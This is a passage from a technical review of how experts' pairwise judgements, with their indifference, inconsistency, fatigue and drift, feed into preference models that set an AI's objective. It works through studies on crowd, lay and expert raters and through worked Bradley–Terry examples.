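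The test cannot prove that the designs are incomparable, because one may be better without her knowing which. It helps to keep increasing the improvement until she clearly prefers one design. If a design has to become €500,000 a year cheaper before she does, "equally good" describes her view poorly. If she is merely unsure, more information or time should narrow the range of savings over which she has no clear preference. If that range stays wide, she may have no exchange rate between yield and energy for the AI to learn.

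Most of the programs and experiments described so far force a choice, which hides this. Regenwetter and colleagues criticise forced choices for the same reason. They find it unrealistic to rule out indifference or a lack of preference when trade-offs are complicated. If the engineer has to answer, she may always pick the cheaper version over the original but toss a coin whenever the 91% design is involved. Her answers will then form a cycle one time in four.

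The preference model will also be wrong, because no set of utilities fits all the answers. The coin tosses imply that the 91% design has the same utility as both versions of the 95% design, but the comparison between those two versions implies that one is much better than the other. This is another reason to offer "I can't say" as a separate answer from "indifferent".

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether people's answers are preferences at all before combining them. They distinguish four kinds of answer and suggest how to recognise and treat each.

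| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Test | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | no preference, but the person answers anyway | repeat the item later | leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | whatever stands out at the time | ask again in other words | improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | a misunderstanding or lack of attention | swap the order of the options | fix the question or screen people |
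| Genuine preference | a real attitude | answers stay stable in all these tests | use for training |

They also suggest checking whether a person's answers agree across different items about the same value. None of these tests can detect someone who consistently interprets the question differently from others. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every test and still disagree.

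The categories are useful, but the tests separate them less neatly than the table suggests. If the engineer repeats only half of her choices on a pair, she may have no attitude, she may find the designs equally good or incomparable, or her priorities may have changed between the answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often people were inconsistent in two data sets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers paired similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

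The figures for PRISM are hard to reconcile. The reported average difference across all 683 pairs is 23.7 points. If only 136 pairs differed by 15 points or more, those pairs must have differed by at least 58 points on average. But the 44 of them with exactly the same prompt, reply and chatbot differed by an average of only 35 points.

The researchers read these 44 cases and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave ratings of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

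The researchers chose the 44 cases because people had changed their minds about identical items, so the cases do not show how often this happens. The categories are also the researchers' interpretation of each case. A person who doesn't know what 50 means on the scale may rate a greeting inconsistently and still know which of two greetings she prefers.

PluriHarms also compared ratings of prompts that the researchers judged to have the same meaning. About 71% of these ratings differed by no more than 15 points, while 17% differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

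In PluriHarms, people who were more consistent than the median rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases ratings towards leniency rather than averaging out.

A weakness of this conclusion is that the filter may favour people who find almost everything harmful. Someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, while someone who uses the whole scale has more room to differ by 15 points. Removing any large group would also change some close verdicts. The 18.6% shows that the result depends heavily on who remains, but not that the new verdicts are better. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve the preference model.

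Filtering can also remove people with real but unusual views. The researchers treated two questions about reverse-engineering an app as equivalent, but one person rated them 93 and 12. That person may have been reacting to the wording, but a security specialist could see a difference that others miss. The researchers' reading of the prompts determines which differences count as errors, so an expert who draws finer distinctions than they do may look unreliable.

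The study gives only indirect evidence about experts' comparisons, because it used ratings, mostly of similar rather than identical items, and did not repeat any pairwise questions. But a developer could easily adapt its test of wording, for instance by replacing yields with losses in some of the engineer's tables.

### Asking experts to resolve their contradictions

One possible remedy is to show the engineer her cycle and ask her to revise it. Most of Tversky's students agreed that preferences should be transitive. One who saw his own cycle said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." In a 1965 study by Kenneth MacCrimmon, which Tversky cites, business executives who saw their own cycles tended to revise them.

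Saiko (2009), in *Specific Characteristics of Applying the Paired Comparison Method for Parameterization of Consumer Wants*, built this remedy into a program. Whenever a new answer conflicts with two earlier ones, the program shows the conflict and asks for a correction. Early on, the expert can change any of the three answers, but later only the newest. Three people compared 28 items with and without this check, and their answers were more consistent when they used it. Their consistency ratios were 0.02 to 0.05, below Saaty's usual limit of 0.1.

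This was almost bound to happen, because the program asked them to remove conflicts as they went along. Saiko did not check whether the revised answers were closer to what the three people wanted. A consistency ratio calculated after such a procedure mainly shows that the procedure worked, and is no longer much evidence of how reliable the judgements are.

Making answers consistent does not by itself make them more accurate. Suppose the engineer's true ranking is A, B, C and her errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a utility gap of 1 between neighbours. She can produce a cycle by making one slip, on A against C, or by making two, on A against B and on B against C. The chances are

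one slip: 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119 = 6.4%

two slips: 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.881 = 6.4%

In this model, a cycle is equally likely to contain one slip or two, whatever the utilities. If the program makes her reverse her newest answer, and each of the three answers is equally likely to be the newest, she recovers the true ranking in a third of the cycles with one slip and in none of those with two. Overall, she recovers it one time in six, the same as if she picked one of the six possible rankings at random. She can do better than that only by thinking about the designs again.

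It would therefore be better to repeat the three questions first, in a new order and without mentioning the conflict. In this example, a cycle caused by random errors would come back in the same direction only 6.4% of the time. If the cycle disappears, the engineer probably slipped, and her new answers are evidence of what she prefers. If it returns, she may be using a rule like counting attributes or ignoring small differences. Showing her all three designs together can help her realise that several small losses of yield add up to a large one. But she will have used the same rule for other pairs, so correcting one cycle is not enough.

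If an expert's priorities depend on the situation, she should say so instead of choosing one ranking, which would hide that dependence. She might put cost first in a normal year and emissions first if a new limit is likely. The AI then has to be told which situation applies.

Asking an engineer to revise a cycle of preferences into a ranking is least useful when she has no preference between the designs or finds them incomparable. She will probably still produce a ranking, because the program prompts her for one and educated people dislike looking illogical. The developer can test whether the ranking reflects a real preference by showing her the original cycle again some weeks later. If she resolves a cycle of three designs by reversing one answer at random, she will arrive at the same ranking one time in three. If she does no better than that over many cycles, she should be allowed to leave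 them unresolved, and the AI should refer choices between those designs back to her.

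## How judgements change during a long session and between sessions

Suppose the engineer compares 75 pairs of designs in one afternoon. At the start she refuses to accept higher emissions for more yield, and an hour later she accepts the same trade. She may be tired, or she may have worked out what she wants. An AI that learns from her should discount the later answer if she was tired and follow it if she had worked out what she wants, but the answer looks the same in both cases.

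### Why answers change

At least five processes can change an expert's answers. They leave different traces when she judges the same pairs again.

| Cause | What changes | Trace in repeated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the task | she makes fewer random errors | late repeats agree better than early ones |
| Fatigue | she makes more random errors | late repeats agree less well, until she rests |
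| A simpler rule | she considers fewer attributes | late answers agree with each other but not with early ones |
| Shifting standards | recent outcomes affect what looks good | answers depend on the pairs just before |
| A change of mind | she wants a different trade-off | late answers differ from early ones, even after a rest |

Statistical models of repeated choice treat learning and fatigue as changes in the *scale* of utility, and the other causes as changes in the weights of the attributes. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, use models of both kinds. Combined, they give the utility of an outcome in question t as

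u_t = α_t (β_1t x_1 + β_2t x_2 + …) + random error

where the x are the attributes, the β are their weights and α_t is the scale. The random error always has the same spread, so a smaller scale means that errors decide more of the answers. Suppose two designs differ by 2 units of utility in the Bradley–Terry model, so the engineer picks the better one 88% of the time. If fatigue halves the scale, the gap shrinks to 1 and she picks it 73% of the time. She still prefers the same design, but if she judges the pair twice while tired, her answers will match 61% of the time instead of 79%. A change in the weights, on the other hand, can reverse which design she prefers.

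An expert who switches to a simpler rule during a session can appear to be improving. If the engineer stops weighing seven attributes after an hour and looks only at cost, her test–retest agreement will rise, but the AI will no longer be able to learn from her answers how she weighs emissions.

Comparisons give some protection against shifting standards. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' average marks on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme marks ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators' rankings agreed better when they were based on pairwise answers than when they were based on marks. If the engineer becomes stricter about both outcomes after a run of good designs, her choice between them should stay the same, unless the run changes how she sees a single attribute. After ten designs with high emissions,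 moderate emissions may seem good to her, and she may give up more yield for them than she would have an hour earlier.

A program that chooses pairs adaptively makes changes in the engineer's judgement harder to detect, because its late pairs differ from its early ones. As the search narrows to good designs, the options become more alike, so the engineer will make more errors even if she isn't tired. Repeating some of the early pairs later avoids this problem.

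### Telling noise from drift

An analyst can separate noise from drift by repeating comparisons, without telling the expert, at several intervals, such as later in the same session, the next day and a month later. If the expert agrees with her earlier choices 80% of the time at every interval, the disagreements are probably noise, because noise doesn't accumulate. If her agreement falls from 85% within a session to 70% after a month, her preferences have probably drifted.

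We can estimate by how much. Suppose she makes errors as often as before, but her preference has reversed in a share s of the pairs. On those pairs, her old and new answers match only if she slipped exactly once, which happens 15% of the time. So

agreement after a month = 0.85 (1 − s) + 0.15 s

This equals 0.70 when s is 0.21. She now prefers the other design in about a fifth of the pairs.

This test needs many repeats. With 100 at each interval, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 11 percentage points, so a fall of 15 points would exceed it. With 20 at each interval, the margin is about 25 points.

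Memory can produce a similar pattern, because the engineer is more likely to recognise a pair after ten minutes than after a month. Swapping the sides and shuffling the order of the attributes makes recognition less likely. Agreement that stays steady as the gap grows doesn't rule out every kind of change. If her priorities depend on her mood that day, she will agree with her earlier choices less often between days than within a day, but no less often after a month than after one night.

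Fatigue needs a separate test because it depends on when in the session the expert answers, not on the interval between a question and its repeat. The analyst can compare how consistently the expert answers repeated questions at the start and end of a session, with repeats ten questions apart in both cases.

The direction of the changes can also help distinguish noise from a shift in judgement. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled passages from research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels. One gave the same label on 61 of 80 hidden repeats, and switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times. Changes this balanced look like noise. The other gave the same label on 67 of 80, and switched to "annoying" twice but never away from it. Two switches are too few to show a trend, but this annotator's share of "annoying"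 labels among recent papers rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next, which was labelled on a different day. The share was flat within each batch. The study used labels rather than comparisons, but the same count works for pairs. An analyst could check whether the engineer switches towards the cheaper design more often than away from it.

### How individuals change within a session

An average over many people can hide a few whose answers change a lot. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, analysed data from 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 small images of things like cats and trucks. Each image has a correct label, so the researchers could track each worker's accuracy through the session. Workers averaged 94.9% accuracy, but for 18 workers, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session.

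These 18 declined in different ways. One was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy around the middle of the session and then recovered completely. A third improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. Nine of the 18, including the last two described here, had passed the attention checks, so such checks miss many of these lapses.

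Large declines were rare, at 0.7% of workers, and chance probably accounts for some of them, especially among workers who were often wrong from the start. But weighing yield against emissions is much harder than labelling a cat, so large declines may be more common when experts make comparisons. A temporary decline also matters more when an AI learns from a single engineer, because there are no other people's answers to offset the errors.

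There is some evidence that practising experts' judgements change more over a day. In a study by Alshabibi and colleagues (2020), cited by Mou and colleagues, 197 radiologists interpreted mammograms. Their specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. This task also had correct answers, and the radiologists did not compare pairs.

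### Falling agreement over several weeks

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) studied a labelling project that lasted about ten weeks. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, with the steepest drop between the fourth and fifth.

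The researchers suspected that the students had begun to label without thinking, so they measured how many times in a row each student gave the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, and the trend was consistent for two of the three students. This is weak evidence of careless labelling, because even a perfectly careful annotator's runs would average about 1.6 if the tweets came in random order with the final mix of labels. The slightly longer runs could just mean that the later batches contained more tweets of one kind.

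Timing predicted agreement better than anything else the researchers tested. When all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute, kappa was 0.98. When their labels were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. The researchers suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. The students may also have sat together and discussed the tweets, although they were supposed to work independently. If so, these conversations inflated the early agreement, and agreement fell partly because they stopped. No student labelled the same tweet twice, so we can't tell from the study whether any one of them became less consistent. The study also did not involve pairwise judgements.

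### The state of the person who answers

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that people who make pairwise comparisons of chatbot responses under prolonged stress, for example because many of the conversations are about violence or self-harm, may start to prefer responses that immediately validate the user's feelings. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but do not measure any change in judgements.

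If a share f of the answers comes from people in this state, and the state raises the chance of choosing such a response by δ, the overall rate rises by f × δ. In one of the paper's illustrations, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, so the rate rises by 3 points. Collecting more answers under the same conditions does not reduce this shift. Checking whether people agree may not reveal it either, because people working under the same conditions may shift together.

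If the hypothesis is right, preferences will drift within a session as the share of distressing conversations grows, and several people's preferences will shift at once when their working conditions change. The hypothesis loses support if no drift remains after accounting for changes in the topics, the chatbot and the instructions. Similarly, the engineer may give more weight to safety in the afternoon if she spends the morning reading accident reports. Comparing her judgements of the same few pairs before and after she reads the reports would show whether she does.

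Average ratings can stay stable even if people's judgements change during a session. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 lay people rated two chatbot responses to each of 20 prompts and said which they preferred. Half read the responses and half listened to them. Participants got faster during the session, but their average ratings did not change, which the researchers took as a sign of greater efficiency rather than declining effort. However, someone who started giving random ratings around her usual average would also get faster without changing her average. Repeating some of the prompts would have shown whether participants could still tell the responses apart.

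### Conflicting results from choice experiments

The most direct evidence on fatigue in trade-offs comes from *discrete choice experiments*. In these surveys, people repeatedly choose between options that differ on several attributes, such as routes with different travel times and costs. They are common in transport research, and typically question members of the public. Hess and colleagues review earlier results, which conflict:

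- Bradley and Daly (1994) gave people up to 16 choices between two options and found that random error increased as the survey went on.
- Phillips and colleagues (2002) found more error in the last six of 12 choices than in the first six.
- Adamowicz and colleagues (1998) found neither learning nor fatigue over eight choices.
- Caussade and colleagues (2005) found learning over the first nine choices, followed by fatigue.
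- Brazell and Louviere (1996) used 96 choices and also found that error fell before it rose.
- Bateman and colleagues (2008) found that the last of 16 answers was the most reliable and that the least reliable ones came in the middle.

Hess and colleagues then analysed several data sets of their own, with up to 16 choices per person, and error did not rise steadily in any of them. They used only surveys that had shown the choices in random order, which they doubt was true of most earlier studies. If everyone gets the hardest choice last, its difficulty looks like fatigue. They also found that the relative weights of the attributes varied from question to question by more than changes in scale could explain. They see this as a possible sign that people were discovering their preferences as they answered.

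In *The first time is the hardest* (2012), people's last eight choices contained less error than their first eight, mainly because the first two choices were very noisy. If this is typical, a session should begin with a few practice pairs that are excluded from the preference model.

Part of the conflict may come from how researchers treat differences between people. Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014), in *Learning and fatigue effects revisited*, argue that whether a study finds learning or fatigue depends partly on whether its model allows people to differ in their preferences and in how noisy their choices are. In a field study by Campbell, Boeri, Doherty and Hutchinson (2015), most respondents had stable preferences and stable error, and nearly all the others showed both learning and fatigue. A survey's average could rise or fall depending on how many such people it included.

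These results suggest that 16 trade-off questions are not too many for most people. They are weaker evidence about the 75 that an engineer might have to answer, because only the experiment with 96 choices was that long, and its participants did eventually show fatigue.

### Kidney allocation over several days

For changes from day to day, the most detailed evidence comes from Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They asked lay people recruited online which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney when only one was available. The patients differed on eight attributes:

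- number of dependent children
- years of life the transplant would add
- alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- degree of obesity
- hours per week the patient could work afterwards
- years on the waiting list
- chance that the body would reject the kidney

Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, about two days apart on average. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. The results cover these 404, who may have been more conscientious than those who dropped out.

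Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the sides and the order of the attributes shuffled. In two pairs, one patient was better on seven attributes and worse on one. In two others, each patient was better on two attributes and they were equal on four. In the last two, each patient was better on four. For each pair, the researchers counted how often a participant gave a different answer from their most frequent one. On average, this happened 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and significantly more often for the four pairs with more evenly balanced trade-offs. People also changed their answers more when they used more attributes or took longer to decide.

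These percentages make the answers look more repeatable than they were. Someone who sees a pair ten times and gives one answer eight times and the other twice departs from her usual answer 20% of the time. But if we pick two of her ten answers at random, they differ in 16 of the 45 possible cases, or 36%. Her test–retest agreement is therefore 64%, not 80%. That is close to the 68% that other lay people reached when they compared chatbot responses twice, three days apart.

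A smaller study by some of the same researchers, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), suggests that accidental choices explain little of this. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the second of two experiments, 82 participants had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They still departed from their usual answer 12–14% of the time on three pairs chosen to divide opinion, compared with at most 1% on three easy pairs. Repeating only easy pairs would therefore have made their preferences look almost perfectly stable.

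### Whether the kidney preferences drifted

The change rates in the kidney study combine repeats from the same session with repeats from different days, so they can't separate noise from drift. Keswani and colleagues therefore fitted a model to each participant's 60 answers in each session and checked how often models from different sessions made the same predictions, correcting for chance. With only 60 answers, two models can differ a lot even if the person hasn't changed, but this kind of error should not grow with the time between sessions. Agreement between the models did fall as that time increased, but only weakly (the correlation was −0.12). There was some drift, but most of the disagreement between models had other causes.

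The researchers split the participants at the median twice, once by how often they changed their answers and once by how much their models changed.

| | Stable models | Unstable models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unstable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

Both groups with stable answers came to rely on fewer attributes over the sessions. The 55 people with stable models but unstable answers kept giving many attributes similar weights, so their changes in answers look like noise around an unchanged preference.

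The 153 people who were unstable on both measures are harder to interpret. The weights in their models changed the most, and the paper reports a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the size of the change. But the researchers measured this change as a running total across sessions, so it could only go up. Random answers would also make the fitted weights change between sessions, and the researchers accept that these people's answers may be partly random.

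AI models predicted the choices of these 153 people less accurately. When the researchers trained a separate model for each participant, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. With a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points, but this model was less accurate than the separate models for all four groups. Noise alone could explain both differences, because random variation in people's choices can't be predicted.

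Drift should also make a model less accurate as it ages. For the 153 people, error increased with the number of questions since training when the model was trained on session 1, 3 or 4, and the result for session 2 just missed statistical significance. This supports drift, but the researchers had selected the group partly because its models differed between sessions, so some decline in accuracy was to be expected.

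The kidney studies most closely match the engineer's task, because people judged pairs with conflicting attributes and saw the same pairs many times. But the participants had no professional experience of allocating kidneys, and their choices had no consequences. Transplant doctors may have more settled views, but they may be just as inconsistent on the hard cases. Experts' judgements may change more over longer periods, as those of the business proposal evaluators seem to have done over three months.

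### Which preference an AI should follow

When someone's preferences change, Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow the earlier ones, the later ones, some combination or neither. They argue that the answer depends on why the preferences changed.

The later preference is the better one to use if the engineer has learned something. She may have begun with a vague wish for low emissions and discovered, after forty comparisons, how much yield she would have to give up. People often form their preferences while choosing, so her later answers may be the first that reflect a considered view.

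If she simplified her rule because she was tired, an AI should arguably follow her earlier preference, since she was still weighing all the attributes when she gave it. But it is hard to tell why someone simplified. In the kidney study, participants with stable answers relied on fewer attributes as time went on, which could mean that they had worked out what mattered or that they had stopped reading the rest.

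If the changes in a person's answers are only noise, the AI should use all the answers. If the person has not yet formed a preference, it makes sense to follow neither the earlier nor the later answers. Keswani and colleagues suggest continuing to ask until the answers settle. When people deliberate carefully over each case and their answers still vary, the AI could follow their current preferences and point out the inconsistencies.

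The researchers conclude that it is often impossible to tell from choices alone why a person's judgements changed, and they recommend collecting reasons as well. The engineer might explain that she now accepts higher emissions because she remembered that the site has a permit for them, which would be a good reason to follow her later answers. If she can't give a reason, the developer could show her the disputed pairs again when she is rested. If she goes back to her earlier answers, the later ones were probably due to fatigue. If she keeps to the later ones, she has more likely changed her mind, but she may also still be using a convenient shortcut. Asking her which attributes she looked at, or changing one she seems to ignore, would help show which it is.

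### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Breaks and shorter sessions.** Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021), as described by Mou and colleagues, compared trainee doctors' drafts of 117,402 radiology reports with the final versions that senior staff had reviewed. The drafts became less similar to the final versions over the working day, with a temporary improvement around midday that was smaller towards the end of the week. This fits the idea that a lunch break helps, but the midday cases may also have been easier, and the study measured similarity between reports, which is not the same as accuracy.

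Splitting a long session seems to make little difference to the AI's performance. In Lin and colleagues' simulations, three sittings of 25 questions worked about as well as one of 75. But the engineer may need a few practice pairs at each new sitting, and spreading the questions over weeks gives their preferences more time to change. Several short sittings within a few days seem a reasonable compromise.

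**Random order.** If the engineer becomes keener on low cost as the session goes on, and the program shows all the large plants last, it will wrongly infer that she cares more about cost in large plants. Random order spreads the change evenly over both kinds of plant, so it doesn't distort comparisons between them, but the overall weight on cost will still be an average of her early and late views. A program that chooses each pair based on earlier answers can't randomise fully, but it can mix in pairs from a random list.

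**Anchor pairs** are fixed pairs that return in every session, like the six in the kidney study, which took up 12 of the 60 questions. They should be close calls, because a change in priorities affects those answers most. If the engineer's priorities shift by half a unit of utility towards one design, her chance of picking it rises from 50% to 62% when the two were equally good, but only from 95% to 97% when it was already 3 units ahead. Answers to close calls are also the noisiest, so a handful of anchors will reveal only large shifts. The anchors should cover the main trade-offs, because a pair that sets yield against cost won't show a change in her view of emissions.

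A preference model can let its weights or scale vary from question to question, as the models of Hess and colleagues do. In their data, allowing the scale to vary had little effect on the estimated trade-offs. A simpler method is to count recent answers more heavily, as Son and colleagues (2024, cited in Keswani and colleagues) do when training language models.

Giving recent answers more weight leaves less data to learn from. If each answer counts 10% less than the one after it, even a long session is worth only about 19 equally weighted answers, which is few for seven attributes. This weighting also assumes that later answers are better. If the engineer tires during the session, it emphasises her worst answers. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend reweighting only when preferences have legitimately changed, and using methods that tolerate noise when the changes are random.

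**Deferring according to current reliability.** Mou and colleagues built a system that either classifies an image itself or passes it to a person. The ideal rule is to pass the image to the person whenever their current chance of being right is at least as high as the system's. The system estimates the person's chance from how far into the session they are and whether they were right on earlier images.

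They tested it with simulated people whose accuracy followed that of the three crowd workers described above. Compared with a system that ignored time, accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7% for the worker with the sharp late decline, and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the one with the mildest changes. When they replayed the workers' real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, but the smallest could be due to chance. The researchers had picked these three workers because their accuracy changed so much, so the gain for a typical worker would probably be smaller. Most of the benefit came from knowing when in the session each worker tended to slip, since withholding all feedback on the person's earlier answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. A developer working with a new engineer wouldn't know her pattern in advance.

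The method is difficult to apply to trade-offs, because no record shows whether the engineer was right to prefer one design. A developer could check whether she still answers anchor pairs as she did when rested, but different answers might mean that she has changed her mind. The preference model is also a weaker substitute for her than the system was in image classification, because it learned its trade-offs from her, whereas the system learned to recognise cats from thousands of correct labels. When her answers become unreliable, it is safer to stop the session and ask her again the next day than to let the model answer for her.

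## How errors pass from the answers into the AI's objective

The AI pursues a preference model that a program fits to the engineer's answers, so a wrong answer does harm only if it changes that model. Fitting can cancel out errors, but it can also produce a wrong objective from entirely correct answers.

### What comparisons reveal about the weights

The simplest preference model is a weighted sum of the attributes:

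u(y) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_k y_k

For each answer, let d be the attributes of the chosen outcome minus those of the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of all the answers together is

L(w) = ∏ 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁d₁ + … + w_k d_k))

with one factor for each answer. This is the *likelihood*, and the program looks for the weights that make it as large as possible.

Suppose the engineer's weights are 0.5 for a percentage point of yield and −0.2 for a euro of energy cost per tonne. If design A has 4 points more yield than design B and uses €5 more energy per tonne, its utility is higher by 2 − 1 = 1, so she picks it 73% of the time. If her errors were twice as large, she would pick it 62% of the time, and the program would find weights of 0.25 and −0.1, but a point of yield would still be worth €2.50 per tonne.

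Comparisons therefore reveal the weights only relative to the size of the noise. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, make the same point about Thurstone's formula and set the size of the noise to 1. Fixing it is harmless for one engineer whose errors are the same size in every pair, because the exchange rates between attributes stay the same.

The program can learn the wrong exchange rates if the engineer's judgements are noisier for some kinds of pair than for others. Suppose a point of yield and a unit of emissions saved are each worth 1 to her, but her errors double when the two conflict. The program correctly learns that a point of yield is worth 1 from pairs that differ only by that point. It then needs conflicting pairs to learn about emissions, and the value it learns depends on which ones it shows her.

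| Conflicting pair | True gap in utility | Gap that the answers imply | Fitted value of a unit of emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point of yield against 2 units of emissions | 1 for the cleaner design | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 point of yield against half a unit of emissions | 0.5 for the higher yield | 0.25 | 1.5 |

The extra noise makes the two options in each conflicting pair look closer in value than they are, which pulls the estimated exchange rate towards the rate at which they would tie. Collecting more answers to the same pairs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

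A better remedy is to ask about both kinds of conflicting pair and have the program estimate a separate noise level for conflicts. In this example, it would recover the true value of 1. Participants in the kidney study changed their answers more often on evenly balanced trade-offs, but this does not prove that conflict adds noise, because the Bradley–Terry model also predicts more changes when two utilities are close.

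### How a wrong form of model turns right answers into errors

A weighted sum fixes the rate at which one attribute trades off against another. Suppose three designs score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two attributes, where higher is better, and the engineer prefers the balanced design to both extremes. No positive weights can reproduce her preferences, because the extremes average (5, 5), so at least one of them always gets a higher total than the balanced design. A program restricted to positive weights would treat her answers as noise. If negative weights are allowed, the program can fit both answers perfectly by making both weights negative, which implies that she wants less of both attributes.

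Something similar happens in a small example from Li, Lai and Yao (2022), in *Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization via Learning-to-Rank*. An imaginary decision-maker wants three quantities to be low and judges each outcome by its largest one. She ranks four outcomes as follows, from best to worst:

- (0.167, 0.167, 0.167)
- (0.2, 0.15, 0.15)
- (0.3, 0.1, 0.1)
- (0.4, 0.05, 0.05)

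The program learns the weights −2.846, 2.524 and 2.742 from three of her answers, all of them correct. These weights put all four outcomes in the right order, but two of them are positive, so the model rewards higher values of quantities that should be low. It gives (0, 0, 0.5) the highest score of any outcome whose quantities add up to 0.5, though she would rank that outcome below all four. Li and colleagues use this example only to explain how training works. Their full method uses a more flexible model and queries the decision-maker regularly, which gives it a chance to correct such mistakes.

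Other models make different assumptions. Li and colleagues list several that researchers have used since the early 2000s.

| Model | What it assumes | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | exchange rates are constant | a preference for balanced designs |
| Sum of curves, one per attribute | the value of one attribute does not depend on the others | emissions that matter more near a town |
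| Worst weighted attribute | only the largest shortfall counts | an improvement in any other attribute |
| Monotonic neural network | improving an attribute never lowers utility | a material that should be neither too stiff nor too soft |
| Polynomial or Choquet integral | attributes can interact in certain ways | interactions outside the chosen form |
| Gaussian process | similar outcomes have similar utilities | a sudden drop at a legal limit |

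The Choquet integral generalises the weighted sum by letting a group of attributes count for more or less than the total of its members' individual weights.

A flexible model can represent more preferences, but it has more to learn from the same answers. Wang and colleagues average the outputs of eight monotonic neural networks. With seven attributes, each network has over 1,700 weights, while 75 answers carry at most 75 bits of information. The model's assumptions therefore determine much of what it predicts about outcomes the engineer has not compared.

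Monotonicity seems to be a useful assumption when it is true. In simulations, Wang and colleagues' monotonic networks found better designs than a Gaussian process on all six test problems. They also beat a weighted sum, except when the simulated expert's utility really was a weighted sum, in which case the simpler model did slightly better. Removing the monotonicity constraint made the results worse. A developer could fit several of these models to the engineer's answers and check whether they recommend similar designs. If they don't, the recommendation depends on an assumption the engineer has never confirmed.

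### Random and systematic errors

If a single answer is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of five answers is right 94% of the time, and the majority of nine 98%. Fitting a utility function averages errors in a similar way. If the engineer judges one pair n times and picks the better design with probability p, the standard error of the fitted gap is roughly

1 / √( n p (1 − p) )

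For p = 80%, the true gap is 1.39. The standard error is 0.5 after 25 answers and 0.25 after 100, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

These figures assume that experts' errors are independent. Suppose experts are right 95% of the time on three-quarters of the pairs, but only 35% of the time on the rest because something in those pairs misleads them. A single answer is right 80% of the time on average, but the majority of five is right only 81% of the time, not 94%. On the misleading pairs, a majority of five is right less often than a single expert.

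When attorneys share a preference for longer documents, collecting more answers can make the wrong choice more likely. Suppose the shorter of two memos is better by 1 unit of utility, but attorneys overrate the longer one by 1.5 units because of its length. Each attorney then picks the longer memo 62% of the time. A majority of five picks it 72% of the time, and a majority of 101 more than 99%.

If someone has recorded the length of each memo, a program can correct for such a bias by fitting a separate weight for length and leaving that weight out when it scores new memos. But this works only if length and quality vary separately, which they hardly did in the attorneys' original comparisons.

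### What simulations with noise have found

The simplest way to simulate an unreliable expert is to reverse a fixed share of her answers, as Lin and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues object that people make more mistakes on close choices. An engineer with a constant error rate of 10% would choose the worse of two designs one time in ten, even when it is worse in every respect.

Wang and colleagues instead add a normally distributed error to the difference in utility. With their usual standard deviation of 0.1, the simulated expert is wrong 46% of the time when the difference is 0.01, 16% when it is 0.1 and 0.1% when it is 0.3. With this noise, their program generally found better designs when it ignored the correlations its networks had learned between the utilities of two outcomes. They suggest that the networks may have learned false correlations from wrong answers.

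Wu and Gardner tested how a program should choose its questions when answers are noisy. Lin and colleagues' rule, EUBO, is ideal only if the expert makes no mistakes. Another rule, the *knowledge gradient*, allows for wrong answers. It takes the expected utility of the option the program would recommend after each of the two possible answers, and averages them, weighted by the probability of each answer. Researchers had previously approximated this average, but Wu and Gardner found an exact formula.

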